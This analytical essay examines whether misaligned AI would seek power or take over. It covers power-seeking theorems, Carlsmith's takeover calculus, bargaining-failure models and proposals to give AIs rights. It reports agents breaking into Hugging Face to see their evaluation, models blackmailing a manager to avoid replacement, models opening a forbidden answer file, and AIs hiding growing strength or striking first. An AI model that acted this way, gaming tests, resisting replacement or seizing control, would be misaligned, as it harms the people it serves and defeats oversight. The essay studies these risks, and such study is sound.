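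Grace also expects buyers to avoid extreme systems, much as employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. But buyers will care most about harm to themselves, and she concedes that they will probably choose more single-minded systems than would be best for society. Since 2022, companies have moved some way along her spectrum towards goal-directed systems. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face to learn more about their evaluation found the sort of strange route that a system acting only on reflexes would miss. This suggests that they are more goal-directed than the weakest systems Grace describes. Her broader point still stands, because a brief, ingenious attempt to improve a test score is far from a sustained effort to control the world.

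Amodei raises a similar objection in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks people who call power-seeking inevitable wrongly assume that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, when real models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and characters from the text they learn from. This does not fully reassure him, because the text includes stories about AIs that rebel. According to Infobae's *¿Se le puede enseñar a una IA a portarse bien?* (2026), Anthropic's researchers think such stories explain why models in tests blackmailed a manager to avoid being replaced. In their view, a model in an unfamiliar situation imitates the cornered machines it has read about in drama. If they are right, a system could try to seize power because AIs in fiction do, without working out what power would be good for. A system without consistent goals would be less likely to carry out a long plan,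 but it could still make an attempt.

### From understanding human values to holding them

The size of the error in a system's goals matters as much as its existence. Thorstad observes that an AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but hardly anyone would expect it to overthrow governments. He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be serious enough to motivate a takeover. A system might care far too little about people losing control, or it might value something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs even a strong concern for people. Suppose a system counts human disempowerment as a loss of one million points and each theorem it proves as a gain of one. If taking over would let it prove two million more theorems, it gains by taking over. If the value it places on theorems levels off at half a million points, no number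 of theorems would outweigh the loss.

Grace doubts that training would leave an AI's values so far from the intended ones. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, because a future shaped by all of them except, say, the dislike of boredom might consist of one pleasant moment repeated forever. Grace replies that people leave out a whole value when they write a list from memory, as a child drawing a face may leave out the nose. But AI learns from examples, and image generators almost never leave out the nose. She makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the values its developers want, since its real goals could be almost anything.

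The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini offer a related reason for hope, which Thorstad takes up. Language models have learned from human writing what people mean by their requests and which limits they take for granted. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined someone asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The system gives tumours to every living person, because this is the fastest way to run its trials. That is a reasonable fear about a machine that receives its goal as a bare formula. But when Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model far from the best available, it refused to infect anyone, because the aim was to save lives.

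This is a good answer to the fear of a machine that takes every instruction literally, but a poor one to the fear of a machine that knows what people want and wants something else. A swindler understands his victims' values very well without sharing them. In the Cold Takes example, the model that flatters the judge needs to understand him better than the honest model does, and both would have given Thorstad the same answer about the tumours. Models also adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for, as Christiano said in a lecture reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026).

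A recent experiment shows that AI models can learn to disobey even a simple instruction. In *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Booth describes how Goodfire, a start-up that studies the inner workings of AI models, gave models maths puzzles and a file with the answers, and told them not to open it. Ordinary training rewarded the models for solving the puzzles however they did it, and they learned to open the file almost every time. They were roughly 300 times smaller than the leading models, so they may have understood less about why cheating is wrong, but the instruction was easy to understand and training did not reward them for following it.

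There is therefore good evidence that understanding does not guarantee good values, but developers can use it in training. In an Anthropic study that Infobae describes, researchers trained a model on 10,000 examples resembling their own tests and kept only the correct responses. The failure rate fell from 22 to 15 per cent. They then rewrote the responses so that the model explained why deception violated its principles and why a person should make the final decision, and the rate fell to 3 per cent. The explanations would presumably have done little for a model that could not follow them. However, after practising on near copies of the test, the model failed considerably more often on problems of a different kind, and an opportunity to take over would be very different from the tests.

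Some researchers have grown more optimistic as models have improved. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) observes that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent in January, even assuming that alignment research makes no further progress. The trend could mean that models that understand human values better also tend to hold them, or that models are getting better at recognising tests.

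To tell these explanations apart, researchers need cases where a model understands a rule, would gain by breaking it, and believes nobody will find out. They can also look inside the model, as Goodfire did in the puzzle experiment. It trained a small detector to recognise internal signs of cheating and penalised the models when those signs appeared. Booth reports that, according to Goodfire, the technique sharply reduces cheating. But a more capable model might learn to cheat without producing those signs, and Goodfire has not yet tried the technique on a leading system.

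## What the mathematical theorems about power-seeking prove

So far, the claim that power serves most goals has rested on examples such as Omohundro's chess program and Bostrom's calculator of pi. A sceptic can reply that people convinced by these examples are projecting human ambition onto machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) answered this by proving that, in a simple mathematical world, it is usually best for an agent to keep its options open and avoid shutdown, even if it has nothing like a human survival instinct. Thorstad accepts the proofs but disputes what they imply about real AI systems. Much of the dispute is about what "power" and "most" mean in the theorems.

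### States, rewards and power

The model is a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe an agent that acts step by step. The world has a finite number of states. In each state the agent can take certain actions, which lead to other states either with certainty or with fixed probabilities. A reward function R gives each state a number, the reward the agent gets for spending one step there. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much future rewards count. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it comes one step later and about 3.5 if ten steps later.

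A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats. V\*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy earns from state s onwards. Turner and colleagues treat each reward function as a possible goal and define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They therefore average the best achievable total over many reward functions:

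POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change that. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into a value per step, so the result does not grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent that has shut down for good gets a single random number forever, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states gets the larger of two random numbers, which is 2/3 on average. An agent with n states to choose from has a power of n/(n+1).

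### What "most" means, and the two theorems

These figures depend on which reward functions go into the average. If we knew that an agent wanted only to be off, the shutdown state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that did not depend on such knowledge, so they count relabellings, which are all the ways of reassigning a reward function's numbers to the states. A comparison holds for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many relabellings favour the comparison as favour its reverse. Ties count, so "most" can mean exactly half. The same definition works for probability distributions over reward functions, which the formula for power requires.

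Let F(s) be the set of futures open to an agent in state s, where a future is a record of how often the agent visits each state, with later visits counting for less. F(s) contains a copy of F(s′) if swapping the names of some states turns F(s′) into a part of F(s). The first theorem links a wider range of futures to greater power:

POWER(s, γ) ≥ POWER(s′, γ) for most reward functions, at every γ, whenever F(s) contains a copy of F(s′).

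The second theorem concerns actions. Let P(s, a, γ) be the probability that action a is optimal in state s. Suppose the futures that follow action a contain a copy of those that follow action a′, and the agent can reach the states on each branch only by taking that branch's action. Then keeping options open tends to be optimal:

P(s, a, γ) ≥ P(s, a′, γ) for most reward functions, at every γ.

The proof pairs each reward function that favors the smaller branch with its own counterpart that favors the larger branch. The larger branch contains a copy of the smaller one, so swapping the names of the states moves the rewards onto that copy and makes the larger branch better. The reward functions that favor the smaller branch therefore cannot outnumber those that favor the larger one.

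Going to a high-power place is still not always the best choice. Power is an average over reward functions, so a place can have high power because it leads to enormous rewards under a few of them, even if going there is a detour under most.

### A fork with three outcomes

In a simple example, an agent must choose between two actions. One shuts it down for good. The other lets it choose between two states, A and B, and stay in either for as long as it likes. If the agent is patient, only the place where it ends up matters. If it never values two outcomes equally, it can rank shutdown, A and B in six possible ways.

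| Best | Second | Worst | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | A | B | Shuts down |
| Shutdown | B | A | Shuts down |
| A | Shutdown | B | Enters the room |
| A | B | Shutdown | Enters the room |
| B | Shutdown | A | Enters the room |
| B | A | Shutdown | Enters the room |

Four of the six rankings send the agent into the room. If the room has n states, each of the n + 1 outcomes comes first equally often, so the share of rankings that send the agent into the room is n/(n+1), or 90 per cent for nine states and 99 per cent for 99 states. Turner and colleagues apply this reasoning to the video game Pac-Man. A player who is about to run into a ghost can reach thousands of long-run outcomes by turning away, but only one by carrying on. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's score.

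The result is weaker for an impatient agent. Suppose an agent values B at 3, shutdown at 2 and A at 1, and has to pass through A to reach B. It must accept a reward of 1 before it gets 3, while shutdown gives it 2 immediately. If γ is 0.9, entering the room is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.8 per step, so the agent goes in. If γ is 0.4, entering is worth only 1.8, so the agent shuts down and the count becomes three against three. Turner and colleagues prove their general result about shutdown for agents that maximise their long-run average reward. We can infer much less from it about an agent like Carlsmith's, which cares only about the next five minutes.

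### Dreamland

The share n/(n+1) depends on how many states the modeller puts in each branch. Thorstad illustrates this with an imaginary Dreamland, a large set of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state represents a harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of every future in the room, so by the second theorem most reward functions favour going there.

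Suppose there are nine states in the room, one shutdown state and 990 states in Dreamland. Without Dreamland, the best outcome is in the room in 90 per cent of rankings. With Dreamland, the room's share falls to 0.9 per cent and Dreamland's is 99 per cent. If this count were a good guide to behaviour, developers could make AI systems safe by teaching them about Dreamland. Thorstad calls this the challenge of threat durability, because a threat is durable only if it has no easy fix.

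A defender can reply that a sophisticated agent would value all the ways of counting sheep about equally, because they are so alike. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but he points out that it abandons the method of counting states. If the agent regards Dreamland as a single outcome, there are 11 outcomes and the room's share goes back up to 82 per cent. We can't choose between 0.9 and 82 per cent without knowing which differences the agent cares about, and the theorems were supposed to work without that knowledge. Most agents would plausibly care about more differences among active lives than among ways of being off, but this is a premise about their goals that defenders have to argue for separately.

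### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people often treat as a single claim called instrumental convergence. Goal realization is the claim that certain things, such as power, would make a wide range of goals easier to achieve in a wide range of situations. Goal pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic goal pursuit is the claim that these agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

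His bank example shows how different these are. Most people work for money, few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a nation state seeking power need not destroy all its competitors, since it may care at least a little about their people.

The theorems support goal realization and, for agents that maximise their reward, some goal pursuit. Thorstad objects that the default argument needs a premise about seeking control over humanity, while the theorems concern avoiding shutdown, a substitution he calls premise shifting. An AI could resist shutdown without trying to disempower anyone. Turner and colleagues suggest a connection, conjecturing that a patient agent would tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents, but they say that they do not yet understand formally when power-seeking disempowers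 others.

One obstacle to proving the conjecture is that agents need not compete for power in this sense. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) imagines a group of friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that they would go along with whatever anyone suggested. Each has complete power over the order without reducing anyone else's. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way. A misaligned AI and its creators might well be in that position, but the theorems cannot show this because their model contains only one agent.

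Thorstad's third challenge is motivational inertness. An agent acts on the values it has, not on those it would have had under some relabelling. Thorstad assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street, and −100, −150 and −500 to robbing, blackmailing and murdering her. Of the 24 ways to reassign those numbers, 18 would lead him to commit a crime. It does not follow that he could easily have been a criminal. If he thought of ten more crimes, the count would go up, but he would be no more dangerous. Both his values and an AI's have causes, and an AI's values come largely from its training.

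The count therefore matters only to the extent that training fails. Suppose developers have a 95 per cent chance of giving a system the goal they intended, under which it accepts shutdown, and otherwise end up with a random relabelling. The chance that the system avoids shutdown is about 5 per cent if 99 per cent of relabellings favour avoiding it, and 3 per cent if only 60 per cent do. Learning that training fails half the time would change the estimate much more, but the theorems do not show how often it fails. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but suspect it may be hard to find one that does not encourage bad power-seeking.

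Turner has since become more critical of the result. In May 2023 he added a note to his post about it, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He thinks it is badly unrealistic about what reward functions do in training. Whether trained models try to get reward is disputed. A model may not maximise the reward that shaped it, and theorems about optimal policies may then not apply to it.

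### Random desires without a drive for power

Even if an AI's goals were random, it might not seek power. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia about whose desires we know nothing. Sia may care about anything, including what it does along the way, and we have no reason to expect it to prefer one possible world to another. In a single choice between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them is to gather resources or save its own life. The room at the fork had an advantage because it offered a further choice, and no further choice follows a one-off decision.

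Gallow does find three biases. One is that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. A gamble over many possible worlds mixes some that Sia likes with some that it dislikes, so the gamble is less likely to be Sia's favourite option than an act with a certain outcome.

Sia is also more likely to keep its desires than to change them in many simple decisions. Suppose that it will take prize a if it changes its desires, but can take either a or b if it keeps them. Two of the three possible results involve keeping its desires, so if all six rankings of the results are equally likely, it keeps them in four of the six. Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list of instrumental goals, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

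The remaining bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize on each of ten days, and the game ends when it takes one. Nine of the ten possible plans begin by waiting, so if all else is equal, Sia will probably wait on the first day.

This comes closest to what Turner and colleagues proved, but Gallow shows that it differs from a bias towards survival. He gives Sia a choice between a safe option, which ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette, which has a one in six chance of killing it. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Sia will probably play, because many plans start with roulette and only one starts with the safe option. Similarly, getting rid of people might leave Sia with fewer choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on it.

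Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either. He concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

Gallow's result is partly due to how many things he lets Sia care about. An agent that might enjoy or detest gathering resources for its own sake is hard to predict. Companies want agents that get results, which will presumably care more about what resources let them do later. But this is again information about goals, which Gallow thinks should come from careful empirical work.

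### Near-absolute power

Tarsney defends a more general version of instrumental convergence. He replaces states and step-by-step rewards with a decision tree, in which choices and chance events lead to one of a finite number of outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility, so it picks the plan with the best average result by its own standards. A position in the tree gives the agent more power if the agent can bring about a larger set of lotteries from there, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. To represent our ignorance of the agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utilities at random, treating all outcomes alike and excluding only an agent that is indifferent to everything.

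Write L(X) for the set of lotteries that an agent can bring about from position X. Tarsney proves, among other things, that:

- If L(X) contains everything in L(Y) and more besides, the agent is more likely to choose X than Y.
- If L(X) extends L(Y) in every direction, the agent chooses X with probability 1.

Survival usually gives an agent more power in this sense, because a living agent can usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. More money, energy or computing power might extend its options in nearly every direction. An agent may also accept some risk to become more powerful.

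Real choices seldom fit these conditions, because gaining one option usually means losing another. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes and two positions. In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 3/12, leaving each of the others at 1/12.

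An easily pleased agent, which values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0, prefers the first position because it gets 1 there and 11/12 in the second. A demanding agent, which values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, prefers the second position because it gets 1/4 there and 1/9 in the first. Neither position is more powerful for every purpose, so we can't say which one an agent will choose without knowing what it wants.

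Suppose a third position offers absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. The demanding agent's prospects rise from 1/4 to 1. The easily pleased agent does as well as in the first position, and no agent that cares only about outcomes does worse by having absolute power. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of such power. He expects it to tempt most of them unless their prospects are already very good or seeking it has very large downsides.

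The theorems may give no prediction in ordinary situations, such as deciding whether to ask for a larger budget, because each option offers a different kind of power. But a system able to take over could exchange its present position for one in which nobody can stop it, and for most goals that position gives it more power. If AI systems instead have rivals of similar strength, and none can get close to absolute power, Tarsney thinks convergence may be of relatively little use in predicting what they will do.

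His argument doesn't cover agents that care about more than outcomes. Such an agent might be averse to seeking power, as Thorstad is to robbing banks. Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about the agent, an aversion is no more likely than an attraction. But developers train their models to dislike seizing power, so we do know something, and the question is again how well the training works.

### What defenders can still claim

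The theorems show that a machine could have reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody gave it a survival instinct, because staying on is useful for many goals. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, points out that part of this argument does not require counting goals. If an agent must keep working for some time to achieve a goal, shutting it down sooner means that it achieves less of the goal. This is true however goals are distributed, so Gallow's results do not undermine it. But Clark concedes that the argument shows only the direction of the incentive, not its strength, and so does not predict what the agent will do.

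Defenders also no longer need to assume a perfect optimiser. A follow-up by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), covers agents that choose in many different ways, including some that learn from experience. The agent must be retargetable, which roughly means that changing its goal can redirect it from one outcome to another. A useful general-purpose assistant would probably qualify, but an agent that always turned left whatever its goal would not. Clark notes that these results still describe tendencies across a range of possible goals and do not establish what any particular agent will do.

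The extension most relevant to real systems starts from the fact that a system's behaviour in training is compatible with several goals. Clark reports that Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued in 2023 that an agent which learns one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. They derived this mathematically, assuming that the agent does learn such a goal, and did not test it on trained models. If they are right, flaws in training would mostly make systems too reluctant to shut down rather than too willing, so developers could not count on their mistakes to cancel out.

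The exact probabilities may not matter much for judging risk. Tarsney remarks that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking tendencies in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, so Gallow's even odds are less reassuring than they sound. But showing that a system tends to seek power falls far short of showing that it would decide to overthrow humanity. Defenders of the takeover argument also have to show that the system would care so little about people, and about how it gets what it wants, that seizing control would be worthwhile to it.

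## Comparing takeover with the system's other options

Seizing control is worthwhile to a system only if it beats the system's other options. An AI that can sell its work and spend the proceeds has more to lose from a failed attempt than one whose owners are about to delete it. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024) therefore compares a system's favourite takeover plan with its best peaceful option. The comparison depends mainly on how much the system would gain from control, how likely it is to succeed, how good the peaceful option is, and how much the system dislikes what it would have to do to take over, such as lying to people or killing them.

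### A choice with numbers

Suppose an AI is certain to get 5 per cent of the world's resources if it stays peaceful. If it attempts a takeover, it gets everything with probability p and otherwise nothing. Suppose also that it values having everything at 1 and having nothing at 0. It attempts the takeover if p, minus any aversion to the act measured on the same scale, is greater than the value it places on its peaceful share.

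If value is proportional to resources, as it might be for an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, the 5 per cent share the AI could get peacefully is worth 0.05. This AI would attempt a takeover even if its chance of success were only one in ten. An AI with diminishing returns cares most about the first resources it gets. If a share x is worth u(x) = 1.05x/(x + 0.05), then 5 per cent of the resources gives it 52.5 per cent of the value of having everything, so it would need better than even odds to attempt a takeover. A third AI values resources proportionally but dislikes seizing power, and counts the act as a loss of 0.5 whether or not it succeeds.

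| What the AI values | Value of peace | Attempts a takeover if p is above | If success is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources, proportionally | 0.05 | 0.05 | Attempts |
| Resources, with diminishing returns | 0.525 | 0.525 | Attempts |
| Resources, proportionally, with an aversion of 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.55 | Attempts |
| Resources, with diminishing returns and an aversion of 0.5 | 0.525 | No value of p | Refrains |
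| A goal that 5 per cent fully satisfies | 1 | No value of p | Refrains |

The same aversion can stop one AI from taking over but not another because they have different amounts to gain. When success is certain, an aversion of 0.5 outweighs the 0.475 that the AI with diminishing returns would gain, but not the 0.95 that the AI with proportional value would gain.

Carlsmith also considers how bad a failed attempt would be for the system. Suppose failure is worth −9 instead of 0, perhaps because people would undo everything the AI had achieved. The AI with proportional value then needs a 90.5 per cent chance of success instead of 5 per cent. It still attempts a takeover when success is certain, because the penalty then never applies. Low odds of success and penalties for failure therefore restrain a system less as it gets stronger. Once success is certain, only the system's values can restrain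 it, either because its aversion is larger than its gain or because its peaceful share already satisfies it.

All five AIs in the table stay peaceful if p is 1 per cent, but only the last two still do at 99 per cent. Bostrom's treacherous turn fits this pattern.

### How much depends on an easy takeover

Carlsmith thinks the classic argument relies heavily on assuming that some AIs could take over very easily, with near-certain success and by many different routes. In an example he takes from Bostrom, an AI told to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Suppose the AI is already 99.9 per cent sure that it has made one, and ruling the world would make it 99.999 per cent sure. If a failed attempt would destroy the paperclip, takeover is worthwhile only when the chance of failure is below about 0.1 per cent.

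The gain also depends on what would be left to rule. Someone might gladly accept a flourishing kingdom but not want one he could conquer only with nuclear weapons. If a takeover destroyed half of all resources, the AI with proportional value would need a 10 per cent chance of success instead of 5. Having partners would also reduce the gain. An AI that had to share the world equally with nine others would need a 50 per cent chance of success if its value is proportional, and 75 per cent if it has diminishing returns.

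Aversions offer less protection when there are many routes to power, because a clever system can look for one that its aversions don't cover. An AI that would never kill anyone might have no objection to designing another AI that would. If the only routes involve lying to people and hacking data centres, developers have a better chance of blocking them all, and Carlsmith thinks even fairly imprecise training against such behaviour might be enough. But developers cannot make a system averse to everything, because it still has to be useful.

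He concludes that the situation would be extremely scary if takeover really were that easy, but that the choice becomes much more complicated if it is even somewhat harder. The harder cases matter to him because AIs that are not yet strong enough to win easily could help people with safety research and security. A commenter on the post is more pessimistic. He expects such systems to place almost no value on any future that people would offer them, and to choose plans that look harmless but improve their position. The worked example leaves out the possibility that an AI with a 30 per cent chance of success, when it needs 52.5 per cent, could accept its peaceful share and quietly work on improving its chances.

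### Barnett's argument for trade

Matthew Barnett, of the AI start-up Mechanize, thinks the peaceful option would usually be better than the default argument assumes. In his comments on Carlsmith's post, he imagines an AI that wants paperclips and campaigns for the right to own its labour. It could then sell its services, get rich and buy an enormous number of paperclips without breaking the law. War would use up resources, and everyone whose plans it threatened would fight back, including other AIs that cared nothing for people. If the AI lost, people could shut it down. Barnett also doubts that AIs would unite against humanity, and thinks a war of conquest would more likely have humans and AIs on both sides.

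Barnett adds that if powerful agents always had reason to seize control from those with different values, as the default argument implies, history should contain far more attempts than it does. His own values differ at least slightly from those of almost everyone else on Earth, yet the rest of the world has not violently disempowered him.

Brian Tomasik argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that agents with different values can do better on average by compromising than by fighting until the winner takes everything. For two equally strong AIs with the diminishing returns described above, splitting the world gives each a value of about 0.95, while fighting gives each 0.5 on average, even if the fighting destroys nothing.

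Critics reply that people keep the peace partly because of conditions that would not hold for a very powerful AI. In an exchange in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* about whether the argument proves too much, one participant imagines a human agent that is perfectly coordinated, powerful enough, and completely indifferent to everyone else's freedom and welfare. He finds it plausible that such an agent would try to take control of humanity, but thinks its behaviour would be hard to predict if it were less coordinated or cared a little about others. No historical ruler has fitted this description, because even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials with interests of their own.

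The economist Garett Jones suggested that the powerful today prefer trading with the powerless to destroying them. *AGI & War* responds that most of the value of production now goes to human labour, so a conqueror who killed the population would destroy most of what he had conquered. If machines did the work, he would lose much less.

Violence also becomes easier as the gap in strength grows. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, consider the objection that the downsides of seizing control might outweigh the benefits. They reply that a sufficiently superior system would find it easy, so the downsides would be small. A system with a better way to achieve its goal might still seek power as well, just as people need water to survive but also look after their health in other ways. They claim only that the argument is credible on current evidence, and think that establishing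 it would take extensive empirical work.

Barnett answers that an easy takeover may still not be worthwhile, because even a small loss is too much if compromise offers nearly as much as conquest. This is correct, but if the loss is small, people could keep the peace only by giving up most of the world. If takeover is certain to succeed and would lose the AI 1 per cent of the value of having everything, peace must offer at least 99 per cent of that value to deter it. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount would need 99 per cent of the world's resources, and even the AI with diminishing returns would need 82.5 per cent.

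His argument also covers only violent or unlawful takeovers. He concedes that it does not address people voluntarily handing control to AIs over time, which could also be a takeover by Christiano's test. The argument is most persuasive for AIs that are strong enough to earn a good living but not strong enough to be confident that a takeover would succeed.

### Why bargains can fail

The bargaining model of war is scholars' main explanation of why rational enemies fight. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) applies it to AIs with roughly human-level power. In the model, people and the AI dispute a stock of resources. The AI would win a war with probability p, and the war would destroy a share d of the resources. Fighting is worth p(1 − d) to the AI and (1 − p)(1 − d) to people.

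If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the resources, each can expect 40 per cent of the original total from fighting. Both therefore prefer any deal that gives the AI between 40 and 60 per cent. In this simple model, the range of acceptable deals is always as wide as the share that war would destroy, because that is what the two sides save by not fighting, so there is always a deal that both prefer to war.

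But a deal may still be bad for people. If the AI has a 95 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy only 2 per cent of the resources, every deal acceptable to both sides gives the AI between 93.1 and 95.1 per cent. Such a deal prevents the destruction, but it divides the resources roughly according to each side's chance of winning. Goldstein thinks these bargaining models don't apply at all to systems far stronger than people, just as they don't apply to humans who step on ant-hills.

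Bargaining can break down because the two sides disagree about who would win a war. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the resources, the AI thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and people think they have a 60 per cent chance. The AI will then demand at least 64 per cent of the resources, and people will demand at least 48. These demands add up to 112 per cent, so no deal can satisfy both sides.

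Goldstein expects this problem to be unusually bad between humans and AIs. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test cannot be converted into its chance of winning a war, and there has never been a war between humans and AIs. The two sides might also analyse the same evidence very differently. People who assume that AIs will always be docile tools may put their own chance of victory at 100 per cent and see no need to bargain. Either side may also bluff. An AI would find it particularly hard to prove its strength, because breaking into a secure network to do so would show people which weakness to repair and might persuade them to shut it down.

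Even if both sides agree about the odds, a deal can fail because nobody can enforce it. This is especially likely when one side is getting stronger. Suppose there are two equal stocks of resources to divide, one this year and one next year. People would have a 90 per cent chance of winning a war this year, but only a 10 per cent chance next year. A war this year would settle who gets both stocks and destroy a fifth of each.

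Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 to people. If they keep the peace, they can get at most the whole first stock this year, worth 1. Next year the AI will give up at most 28 per cent of the second stock, because it could expect 72 per cent by fighting. People can therefore expect at most 1.28 from peace, so they attack now. Both sides would prefer a deal in which people took all of the first stock and half of the second. But next year the AI would have no reason to hand over the half it had promised, and people know this.

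By the same logic, the AI has a reason to strike first or to hide how fast it is improving. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example of a state acting before a rival grew stronger. Sudden jumps in ability are more dangerous than gradual improvement, which gives the two sides a chance to renegotiate. He therefore proposes, as one remedy, capping increases in AI capabilities.

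Some deals would themselves shift the balance of power. An AI that accepts an off switch becomes easier to defeat, as do people who let an AI improve itself. Compromise on either is unusually hard because the side that gives way is then less able to make the other keep its word.

A reader of Goldstein's online introduction to the paper objected that AIs and humans are unlikely to form two united parties. Goldstein replied that his analysis requires only that one AI, or several acting together, become strong enough to compete strategically with states. Disunity would still make bargaining harder, since an agreement with one group of AIs would not bind the others.

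### Rights and payments

People could also use law to make the peaceful option more attractive, as *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes. The paper notes that an AI is currently its developer's property, so the developer can delete or retrain it at will. A company has good reason to do so if, for example, its goals overlap 40 per cent with the AI's and would overlap 80 per cent with a replacement's. Threatening the AI with legal penalties would achieve little, since it already expects to lose everything.

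Salib and Goldstein represent the resulting conflict as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. Attacks by people include shutting the AI down or retraining it. The numbers in the game are illustrative.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **The AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

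Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000, though each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A contract not to attack wouldn't solve it, because if the AI overthrew humanity, no court would be left to enforce the contract.

A right not to be deleted is a fragile way to keep an AI obedient. Suppose the right gives an obedient AI 1,500 and leaves 3,500 for people who exploit its work. The AI then prefers obedience to mutual conflict, and people prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. But if attacking an undefended opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would work, because the AI would need more than 1,000 to prefer obedience and people would need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it. People also get less for as long as they honour the right, so the AI has reason to expect them to abandon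 it.

Salib and Goldstein instead propose rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, which companies already have. An AI might then invent a vaccine in return for computing power that it could use as it liked. Both sides gain from such a bargain, and it is small enough for courts to enforce. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each, slightly more than a successful attack. Fines and other penalties could also start to deter an AI that had property to lose.

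The calculation assumes that the two sides can count on trading for a long time. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But if each trade has a 0.1 per cent chance of being the last, the series is worth only 3,000 on average, however long it might continue. It is worth more than 5,000 only if that chance is below 0.06 per cent. Larger trades would raise this limit, but an AI that expects its developer to retire it soon has much less reason to value future trades.

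Trust remains a problem even if trade lasts. An agent that expects an attack still does better by attacking, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. If peaceful trade would be worth a total of 6,000 to each side, each has reason to cooperate only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. If trade would be worth 10,000, a chance above one in six is enough. Rights can therefore make peace possible without guaranteeing it, and they work better when there is more to gain from trade.

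People must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that this could remain true even if AIs were better at every task. An AI whose research earns 1,000 dollars an hour would rather pay a person 30 dollars to inspect some cables than spend an hour doing it, even if the AI would do the job better. This shows that the AI gains by hiring the person. But a system strong enough to safely take the land and energy that the person uses might gain more by taking them, and the example doesn't rule that out.

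Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace among humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. In neither case could one side dispense with the other at little risk. Salib and Goldstein limit their proposal to moderately powerful AIs, and accept that a system that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from people.

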